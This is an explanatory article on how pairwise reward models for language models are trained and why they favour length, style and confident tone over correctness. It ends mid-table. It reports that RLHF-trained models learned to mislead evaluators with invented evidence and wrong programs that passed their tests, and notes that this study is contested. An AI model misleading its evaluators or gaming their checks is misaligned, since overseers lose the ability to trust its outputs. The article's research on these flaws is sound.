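# How pairwise reward models for language models are trained and where they misjudge correctness

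## What a reward model compares and what its choice is used for

A reward model is a machine-learning model that estimates which of several answers to the same request is best. Developers of language models train it on human comparisons, then use it in place of human readers. They do this because time and money limit people to comparing some tens of thousands of answers, while training a language model may require judging thousands of new answers at every step. However, both readers and models trained on their choices can prefer a well-written wrong answer to a plainly written correct one.

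The *prompt* is the text given to a language model, usually a question or an instruction, and the *answer* is the text the model produces. The *policy model* is the language model that writes the answers. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action; for a language model, the next action is the next piece of text. A *preference pair* is a prompt with two answers, one labelled *chosen* (better) and one labelled *rejected* (worse). The label may come from a person, another language model, or a program that compares the answer with a known solution.

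The term *reward model* covers several designs. A *scoring model* reads each answer separately and gives it a number, and the answer with the higher number is preferred. A *comparison model* reads both answers together and outputs which is better. A *generative judge* is a language model that writes its verdict as text, often after some written reasoning, and it may grade a single answer or compare two. A scoring model's numbers have no natural unit or zero point, so a score of 4.5 means little without the score of another answer to the same prompt.

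The usual measure of a reward model is its *pairwise accuracy*, the share of preference pairs in which it prefers the chosen answer. For a scoring model $R$ and a set $D$ of pairs, with prompt $x$, chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, it is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\in D}\mathbb{1}\left[R(x,y_c) > R(x,y_r)\right],$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it fails. Guessing gives 50%. The measure ignores margins, so a win by a hair counts as much as a win by a mile. It is also a measure of agreement with the labels, whatever the labels happen to record, and that can be some way from being right.

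### Training on the verdicts, and selecting with them

The main use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start from a language model that already gives passable answers and repeat a short cycle:

1. The policy model writes one or more answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores every answer. (If it is a comparison model, it judges pairs, and a program combines the results into one score per answer.)
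3. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy model's weights a little, so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less.
4. The changed policy model writes new answers, and the cycle starts again.

The method predates its use in language models. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of agents playing Atari games or moving simulated robots, fitted a reward function to their choices, and trained the agents on it. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended it to general instructions. Their labellers preferred the answers of a trained model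 with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

In step 3 developers seldom let the policy model chase the score freely. Stiennon and colleagues trained on a reduced reward,

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the current policy model gives to the answer, $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the same model gave it before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lowers the reward for an answer that has become much more probable. This keeps the policy model from producing only one kind of answer. It also keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores for unfamiliar text are unreliable.

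Many developers now use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares answers to the same prompt with each other. The researchers behind *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a language model from the chip maker NVIDIA, drew 16 answers per prompt and gave answer $i$, with score $r_i$, the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. The update then pushes up the probability of every word in an answer with a positive advantage and pushes down every word in an answer with a negative one. The policy model gets the number and nothing else; the reason for a good score is invisible to it.

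The other use is *best-of-N* selection. The policy model writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the user sees only the top one. This leaves the policy model's weights unchanged but requires generating N − 1 extra answers for every prompt. Developers also rank answers to a large set of prompts this way and fine-tune a model on the highest-ranked ones.

A reward model that does well in one of these roles may not do well in the other. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) scored 113 reward models on a benchmark in which the model must pick the one right answer out of four, and then used each model to choose the best of 16 answers on a range of standard tasks. Benchmark scores correlated closely with performance on those tasks (0.87). In reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, the link was weaker. Reward models with very low benchmark scores gave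 poor results, but those with middling or higher scores produced policy models that were about equally good. A high-scoring reward model could even do badly if it and the policy model came from different base models. Accuracy therefore seems necessary for useful training, but it is far from sufficient.

### Where preference reward models still do the judging

Developers have moved to automatic checks for much of mathematics and code. According to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), rewards from rules or verifiers are now the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning, while learned preference rewards are used for open-ended prompts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, argues for checks because a program gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing to run, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that a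 policy model can exploit. The guide also acknowledges that most open-ended helpfulness can't be checked this way.

Recent training recipes mostly follow that division of labour, though the boundary is not sharp. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) trains on 21 task environments, including mathematics, code and chat. It uses a generative judge fitted to human preferences throughout that stage and again in a separate RLHF stage at the end. The judge in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reads two answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. It compares all pairs among the 16 answers, or 120 pairs per prompt. In one run of 160 steps, RLHF raised the model's creative-writing score on the ArenaHard v2 benchmark from 40.6 to 71.2. ArenaHard also uses a language model as judge, so this large gain shows that training on one model's judgments raised the scores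 given by another, but not how far human readers would agree.

Reward models that are trained on human comparisons and give each answer a single score have become less common. DeepSeek stopped using them in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). On tasks that are hard to verify, the policy model now judges answers using written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its judgments and its answers. Human preference data is still used, however. NVIDIA collected more of it for the chat training in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), and had a judge compare every answer with one fixed answer from another company's open model.

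Learned judges are also used in technical subjects, because much technical work cannot be checked by a program. Without such a check, only the judge can keep a wrong answer from being rewarded. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* used a language model to judge code repairs in one stage because most of the problems came without an environment in which to run the code. The paper's RLHF stage also aimed partly at mathematics and coding questions that have no automatic check.

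### Liking, presentation and correctness

When a reward model ranks one answer above another, the ranking may reflect what people like, how the answer is presented, or whether it is correct. These qualities often occur together, because people who know a subject tend to write about it clearly and readers tend to like the result, but an answer can have one without the others.

Sometimes correctness plays no part in the comparison. Malik and colleagues include requests such as naming a colour of the rainbow, where "red" and "green" are equally good replies and any strong preference between them is arbitrary. Preferences can also depend on who is judging. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and themselves, and do not claim to capture human values in general.

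A *surface feature* is an aspect of an answer's presentation, such as length, formatting or tone, that can change while its correctness stays the same. A model fitted to human choices has no direct access to the reasons behind them. If the chosen answers in its training data are longer on average, the model may come to rely on length to predict which answer was chosen, even if nobody meant to reward length itself. Researchers at OpenAI warn on the company's alignment blog that reward models can pick up habits such as sycophancy and superficial stylistic preferences from large sets of human data.

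A reward model can respond to both content and presentation. Stiennon and colleagues took accurate summaries and swapped the roles of the people in them, so that whoever did something in the original post now had it done to them. Their larger reward model preferred the unswapped summary 97.2% of the time. They also had labellers make small edits that improved a summary. When these edits made the summary shorter, the same model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges. The model had learned a good deal about what the text meant, but it had also learned to favour longer summaries, and its single score combines the two. To measure them separately, a tester has to change one while keeping the other fixed.

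### Three answers about Schrödinger's cat

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, a test set for reward models, give a small example of this. The prompt concerns Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat shares a sealed box with a radioactive atom and is, figuratively, both alive and dead until someone looks. They put three answers to an open scoring model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B:

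| Answer | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The cat illustrates quantum superposition | Correct | 4.48 |
| The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" | Wrong | 4.47 |
| The wrong sentence plus a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics | Wrong | 4.66 |

Superposition means that a system is in a combination of several states. Entanglement is a link between the states of two or more particles. The first two answers differ only in which of these terms they use, and using the correct one raises the score by 0.01. The second and third differ only in the closing clause, which doesn't correct the error but raises the score by 0.19.

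The researchers picked this single example to make a point, and there are two reasons to interpret it cautiously. First, a physicist could object that "entanglement" is a reasonable word here, since in the standard treatment the cat's state does become entangled with the atom's. Second, although Liu and colleagues attribute the third answer's score to its length, the extra clause also adds a remark that some readers might enjoy. The example doesn't include a correct answer with the same clause attached, which would have helped to separate the two effects. Length is still the likely explanation, and the near-tie between the first two answers does not depend on it.

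Pairing the correct answer with each of the other two gives two preference pairs, with the correct answer as the chosen response in both. The model scores the correct answer 0.01 points higher in the first pair and 0.18 points lower in the second, so its pairwise accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. In a best-of-three selection, the user would see the third answer because it has the highest score.

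Reinforcement learning would do something worse, making the policy model more likely to write the wrong word. Suppose the policy model had written these three answers as a group, and ignore any penalty for drifting from the original model. The mean score is 4.54 and the standard deviation 0.087, so the GRPO formula gives the answers advantages of about −0.65, −0.76 and +1.41. Dividing by the standard deviation has turned small gaps between the scores into large ones. The three advantages cancel out over the opening words, which all the answers share. Where the answers first differ, "superposition" gets −0.65, while the wrong word, "entanglement", appears in the other two answers and gets −0.76 and +1.41, or +0.65 in total.

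## Training a scoring model on preference pairs

A scoring model starts as an ordinary language model, which turns its input text into a long list of numbers called the *hidden state*. The last layer turns the hidden state into a number for every word or word piece in the vocabulary, and these numbers determine how likely each piece is to come next. To build a reward model, developers replace that layer with one that outputs a single number. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of misalignment in reward models, describes this as replacing $d \times |V|$ weights with $d \times 1$, where $d$ is the length of the hidden state and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, 4,096 weights replace about 525 million. The other layers stay, so the reward model begins with whatever the language model had learned about subjects such as physics or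 arithmetic.

Training then runs like this:

1. The model reads the prompt with the chosen answer, and the new layer turns the hidden state at the last word into a score.
2. The model reads the prompt with the rejected answer and produces another score.
3. A loss function compares the scores. The loss is large if the rejected answer is well ahead.
4. The training program adjusts the weights of the whole network to lower the loss, then moves on to more pairs.

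Training a scoring model is a small job by the standards of language models. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used 51,200 pairs in batches of 128, so one pass through the data took 400 updates.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The loss comes from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a ranking. If answers A and B have scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

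$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference between two responses' scores determines the predicted probability that judges prefer the higher-scoring one. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. This difference is the logarithm of the predicted odds, so adding differences multiplies the odds. If judges prefer A to B by 2 to 1, and B to C by 2 to 1, the predicted odds that they prefer A to C are 4 to 1. No set of scores can describe judges who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

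Fitting the formula means finding weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair, with $\Delta = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta),$$

and its gradient with respect to the model's weights $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta r(x,y_c) - \nabla_\theta r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Each update moves the parameters against the gradient, raising the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ is the probability the model gave to the rejected answer being preferred. It is 0.05 when the chosen answer is already 3 points ahead, so the pair has little effect, and 0.95 when the chosen answer is 3 points behind.

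Liu and colleagues' scores for the answers about Schrödinger's cat illustrate the formula, if we treat them as Bradley–Terry scores. The correct answer, which scored 4.48, is again the chosen answer in both pairs.

| Rejected answer | $\Delta$ | Probability given to the right choice | Loss | $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Entanglement" | 0.01 | 50.2% | 0.688 | 0.498 |
| "Entanglement" plus the closing clause | −0.18 | 45.5% | 0.787 | 0.545 |

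A model that gave every answer the same score would have a loss of 0.693 on each pair. If a model scores the preferred answer slightly higher in one pair and slightly lower in another, pairwise accuracy counts the first pair as a full success and the second as a full failure, but the loss is almost the same for both because the scores within each pair are nearly equal.

### Only differences within a prompt are fixed

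Adding 100 to all three cat scores would not change their differences, the probabilities or the loss. The same is true for any other prompt and any other constant. The training data determine only how far apart the scores of two answers to the same prompt should be, so the scores have no natural zero point. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows theoretically that neural networks can approximate the true reward up to an additive constant.

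Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt does not affect best-of-N selection or GRPO, since both compare answers to the same prompt. The constant does matter if a developer uses a fixed cut-off across prompts, such as keeping every answer that scores above 4 for a new training set. Because the constant can differ between prompts, some prompts may then contribute many poor answers and others no good ones.

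The loss also ignores how strongly the labeller preferred the chosen answer, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of adding a rating of this gap to the loss. Neither consistently beat the plain version, which the researchers attribute partly to noise in the ratings.

### How a surface feature gains weight

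Real reward models have billions of weights, but two are enough to show how length can come to outweigh correctness. Suppose the reward is

$$r = w_c \times \text{correct} + w_l \times \text{longer},$$

where each feature is 1 or 0. Every pair has one correct and one wrong answer, and one of the two is longer. (A scoring model reads one answer at a time, so strictly it would have to go by the number of words. If all the long answers are equally long and all the short ones equally short, the arithmetic is the same.) Labellers pick the correct answer 70% of the time when it is the longer one and 40% of the time when it is the shorter one. The Bradley–Terry formula then requires

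$$w_c + w_l = \log\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85, \qquad w_c - w_l = \log\frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx -0.41,$$

which gives $w_c \approx 0.22$ and $w_l \approx 0.63$.

The model predicts the labellers' choices at exactly the right rates, and it has learned to reward correctness. But when the correct answer is shorter, the wrong one always scores 0.41 higher. Choosing the higher-scoring answer therefore gives the wrong one in every such pair, although the labellers preferred it only 60% of the time.

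The same effect can also help. When the correct answer is longer, the model always picks it, even though the labellers picked it only 70% of the time. The model's choice depends on which answer the labellers picked more than half the time. If they had picked the short correct answer 55% of the time instead of 40%, the model would have picked it every time.

Pairwise accuracy does not reveal the problem. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the model agrees with the labels in 65% of pairs, and no other rule based on these two features could do better. But it picks the correct answer in only 50% of pairs, while the labellers picked it in 55%. The weights would affect reinforcement learning more directly, because lengthening a short answer raises the reward almost three times as much as correcting a wrong one, and is usually easier.

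Length can also gain weight when labellers don't care about it at all. Suppose they pick the correct answer 80% of the time whatever its length, correct answers happen to be longer in 75% of pairs, and the model cannot tell whether an answer is correct. The longer answer wins in

$$0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 65\%$$

of pairs, so the fit gives $w_l = \log(0.65/0.35) \approx 0.62$. That is practically the weight that biased labellers produced, but the cure is different. Here a developer could bring $w_l$ to zero by balancing the data, so that correct answers are longer in exactly half the pairs. With the biased labellers, balancing would change nothing, because the two weights do not depend on the mix of pairs.

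### The reward inside a DPO model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits the Bradley–Terry formula without a separate reward model. It starts from the usual aim of RLHF, a high score less a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. For any reward $r$, the policy that does best by this standard has a known form:

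$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

It is the original model with the high-reward answers made more probable, and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry loss needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy model $\pi$ itself:

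$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

After training, the log ratio of the two probabilities serves as an *implicit reward*. An answer scores well if the trained model assigns it a much higher probability than the original model, called the *reference model*. Because the loss has the same form, the labels can still give too much weight to length or tone, but that preference is now trained directly into the model that writes the answers.

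Liu and colleagues compared DPO models with ordinary scoring models from the same family, Tulu 2.5, trained on the same preference data. These are their pairwise accuracies on RM-Bench, in per cent:

| Preference data | Scoring model | DPO with reference model | DPO without reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
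| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

With the reference model, DPO was 2 to 5 points ahead on every dataset. Without it, the score is the trained model's log-probability, and accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points. The researchers conclude that much of DPO's accuracy depends on the reference model. That makes sense, because a raw log-probability drops with every extra word and favours stock phrases, and dividing by the reference model's probability removes most of both effects. Still, the results come from one model family, and all the accuracy figures are closer to guessing than to reliable judgement. Scoring with DPO also means running two language models over each answer instead of one.

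### Why small errors get weak corrections

The two-feature example assumed that a model can learn about correctness as easily as about length. The gradient gives a reason to doubt it. Write the score as $r = w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the hidden state at the end of the answer and $w$ holds the weights of the new output layer. For those weights, the size of the gradient is exactly

$$\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\lVert h_c - h_r\rVert,$$

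the model's error multiplied by the distance between the two hidden states. Xie and colleagues show that, if the network is reasonably smooth, the same product limits the gradient for all the other layers.

Two pairs that the model gets equally wrong can receive very different corrections, because the size of the correction also depends on how far apart the two responses' hidden states are. A refusal and a harmful reply have little in common, so their hidden states lie far apart and the correction is strong. A working program and a copy with one bug have nearly identical hidden states, so the correction is weak. On RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark with four categories of pairs, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances between hidden states and the smallest gradients.

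Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance in recent batches and divides it by the pair's own distance. Across four combinations of two small base models and two datasets, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs rose by 3 to 8 points, and the average over all categories rose by 1 to 2. But the method is sensitive to the choice of scale. With a fixed scale instead of the running average, reasoning accuracy fell to 65%, ten points lower than with the plain loss.

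NormBT's gains were also smaller on a harder test, the RM-Bench pairs in which the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the right one. On these pairs, it raised accuracy only from 29.5% to 32.5%. These results suggest that weak corrections are a minor part of the problem.

### Answers from unfamiliar writers

Bradley–Terry models score unfamiliar text unreliably, and Hong and colleagues put this down to the way the loss inflates hidden states.

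The loss never reaches zero. In the two-feature example the weights settled at finite values because labellers disagreed about pairs that looked the same to the model. A network with billions of weights can tell nearly every pair apart, so it can always lower its training loss by widening the gap between chosen and rejected. That gap is

$$\Delta = \lVert w\rVert\;\lVert h_c-h_r\rVert\,\cos\psi,$$

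where $\psi$ is the angle between $w$ and $h_c - h_r$. Hong and colleagues found that $\lVert w\rVert$ stays close to its starting value of 1. The growth has to come from the hidden states, and over one pass through the data the distances between them did grow, with an increasingly long tail of extreme cases. The researchers' hypothesis is that this spread in the size of hidden states is the main cause of poor generalisation.

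One study trained reward models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on answers from 17 language models. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, supplied the labels, which were treated as correct. On new answers to the training prompts from the same 17 language models, a reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B ranked 85% of pairs in the same order as ArmoRM. The study reports its other results as rank correlations, which are converted here to shares of pairs. Agreement was still 85% on new prompts answered by the same language models. It fell to 80% on the training prompts answered by four new language models, and to 79% when both the prompts and the language models were new.

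The scoring model loses no points on unfamiliar questions but loses five or six on answers from unfamiliar models. Poor generalisation may not explain all of that loss. The 17 models that wrote the original answers ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker ones, whereas the four new ones were all small instruction-tuned models, and answers of similar quality are harder to rank.

Changing the loss gives better evidence for the hypothesis. A variant that pushes scores further apart did worse than the plain loss for every model in every test. One that removes the size of the scores did worst of all, so size must carry some useful information. The proposed method, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, penalises the square of the average score in each batch. It matched or beat the plain loss nearly everywhere, but the gains were small, at most about one more pair in a hundred judged correctly.

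The reason the penalty works is less clear than Hong and colleagues suggest. They describe it as restraining extreme scores, but their formula depends only on the batch average, so it pushes every score in the batch by the same amount. Its direct effect is to fix the average score, which the Bradley–Terry loss leaves free. Any narrowing of the spread must be indirect.

Results for a model with 8 billion parameters on RM-Bench suggest that the penalty mostly changes how much style counts:

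| Pairs in RM-Bench | Plain loss | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer has the more elaborate style | 47.8% | 55.7% |
| Both answers have the same style | 74.0% | 72.5% |
| Right answer has the more elaborate style | 88.4% | 81.9% |
| All pairs | 70.1% | 70.0% |

The two-feature model would give this result if $w_l$ fell and $w_c$ did not change. Accuracy improves on pairs where style favors the wrong answer, worsens where it favors the right one, and hardly changes where style is equal. The model became less biased but no better at spotting errors, and its accuracy on mathematics fell from 62.1% to 60.1%. When Xie and colleagues added the same penalty to a model with 2 billion parameters, its average score on RewardBench did not change.

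Weakening a reward model's preference for style can still be useful. Hong and colleagues trained one small policy model against a reward model with a milder penalty and another against a reward model without the penalty. The first policy wrote answers 39% shorter and had a slightly higher length-corrected win rate (9.0% against 8.4%) on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 as the judge.

### What the base model and extra epochs change

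Changing the base language model can affect these results much more than changing the loss, which moved most of them by a point or two. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues trained 120 Bradley–Terry models, varying the base model, preference data, learning rate and number of epochs (passes through the data). These are the best runs for several base models, all trained on the same combined preference data. Guessing gives 25% on maths and safety.

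| Base model | Average | Maths | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 64.9 | 61.2 | 82.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 68.2 | 57.9 | 89.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 68.7 | 62.8 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 61.7 | 89.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained only | 68.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 71.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 76.1 | 69.9 | 88.4 |

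The two Tulu models are built on Llama 3.1 8B, so the first four rows share one pretrained model and differ only in later training. Later training alone shifts the average by 8 points. Reward models also keep strengths and weaknesses of the models they are built on. Qwen's instruction-tuned models are good at maths, and the reward model built on the 7B version did better at maths than one built on a Llama ten times its size. Its lead over the large Llama is only about three questions out of 183, but its ten-point lead over the 8B Llama is less likely to be due to chance. The same Qwen model came last on safety.

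A scoring model also inherits a bias towards its base model's writing. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each group of reward models built on the same base model slightly preferred answers from that model or its relatives, even when the comparison included only reward models trained on the same preference data. Part of what a scoring model rewards therefore comes from its base model, before any training on preference pairs.

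Developers have usually trained reward models for only one epoch to avoid overfitting, but Malik and colleagues found that a second epoch often helped. With Tulu 3 8B and a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, the average score was 60.0 after one epoch, 63.5 after two and 61.9 after three. At a learning rate about seven times higher, the score fell with each extra epoch, from 55.6 to 52.9 to 49.8. Eight of their eighteen best models were trained for two epochs.

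The average score can hide a decline in one subject. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, trained on 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, averaged 63.4 after one epoch and 63.7 after two, but its maths score fell from 70.5 to 64.5, and then to 61.2 after a third epoch. The Tulu models showed no such steady fall at the same learning rate, so the decline may be specific to Qwen, which started with more mathematical skill. The extra epochs may have taught Qwen more about GPT-4o's preferences while reducing some of its original mathematical ability.

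## Where the preference labels come from

Preference labels come from people, language models and programs that check answers. Some developers instead pair an answer from a strong model with one from a weak model, and mark the strong model's answer as chosen. Each source introduces its own mistakes, and a reward model trained on the labels learns those mistakes too.

### How far human annotators agree

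Annotators usually see a prompt with two answers and say which is better and by how much. Some projects allow a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset whose annotators had to choose one answer, though they could skip a task they felt unable to rate.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual votes behind two datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 with three to five. Leaving aside pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with high disagreement, so it understates how much annotators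 disagreed.

Annotators disagreed mostly about matters of taste. When the researchers sorted samples of disputed pairs by cause, the level of detail contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in the answers contributed in 14% and 24%. (A pair could have several causes.) Reward models trained on these datasets favored one answer about as strongly on disputed pairs as on pairs where all the annotators agreed.

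People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. When their first preference had been slight, they repeated it in 17 of 29 cases, which is close to chance. The sample is tiny. People were also asked which answer they would like to receive, so judgements of fact may well be steadier. Strength of preference also mattered in a larger audit of HelpSteer3, a later NVIDIA dataset. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that strong preferences from some annotators predicted more agreement from another annotator whose vote was held back. Strength ratings therefore contain some information, even though Xie and colleagues gained little by adding them to the loss.

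Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels record no preference. People asked about something they have never considered will still form an answer on the spot, using cues such as wording and order. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

High agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, because annotators can all miss the same error. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that Ouyang and colleagues tended to turn away applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time, so some of the agreement came from how they selected annotators.

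### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone changes how many errors people find in it. Five language models wrote 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For all but a baseline group of answers, a hidden instruction told the model to sound authoritative and persuasive, to sound cautious and uncertain, or to vary the complexity of its language. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked each answer for several kinds of error. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which the crowdworkers and the researchers found a factual error.

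| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, but the researchers found them the least accurate. Crowdworkers reported errors more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, about a fifth as often in ordinary ones, and less than a tenth as often in assertive ones.

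The researchers knew the hypothesis they were testing, which makes their column less reliable. It also covers only 300 answers across five kinds of instruction, or about 60 per row, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. The cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the gap between the two columns in the assertive row is far too wide to be due to sampling.

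Crowdworkers probably missed some errors because they worked quickly. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which suggests they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Even so, they agreed fairly well with one another. In the study's first experiment, their agreement on factual errors, corrected for chance, was 0.64, where 1 is perfect.

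Those workers were looking for errors, but a preference label usually records only which answer the rater thought was better overall. When Hosking and colleagues had a separate group rate overall quality, refusing a request lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Ratings of quality and assertiveness were correlated at 0.68, although that might partly be because better answers sound more assured.

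### When the annotator cannot solve the problem

To tell which of two solutions to a hard problem is right, an annotator has to solve the problem or find the faulty step. An annotator who can do neither must still choose, often within minutes, and can only judge by whether the steps seem to follow, the notation looks professional, and the writer sounds sure. These choices are right more often than chance, because clear writing and correctness often go together. But the resulting label reflects the presentation, and it enters the reward model's training data in the same form as a label from someone who did the mathematics.

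*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* relates the share of correct labels to the annotator's ability and the difference in quality between the two answers. Hard problems with subtle errors lower that share because annotators are less able to judge them and the answers are closer in quality.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens when a policy model trains on this kind of judgement. Their models either answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, or wrote programs. For the questions, the reward came from a reward model fitted to human judgements, either on the same task or from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For the programs, it came from two easy unit tests, which stood in for a hurried human reader. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge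 an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more when they were right.

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs after training, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The table shows how often they approved incorrect outputs.

| Task and training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
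| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy unit tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators put in slightly more effort on programs written after RLHF than on those written before, spending longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing more tests. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented evidence that readers found more convincing. Their wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

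Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, raise a serious objection to this study. They found bugs in its code that made the training unrealistic. In the question task, the code cut the passages so short that around 87% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer, so the model could learn little except persuasion. When they repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer base model and the bugs fixed, training greatly improved correctness. They reran only one of the three settings, and they do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

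The study is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but better evidence about how readers judge answers. The bugs affected how the models came to write persuasive wrong answers, but people given three minutes and a long passage still approved most of those answers.

### Labels without a human reader

Language models now write many of the labels in public preference data, because they are fast and cheap. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, measured how well such labels matched a set that people had verified with search engines and other tools:

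| Annotator | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models guided by human labels and similar verified pairs | 93% | 84% |

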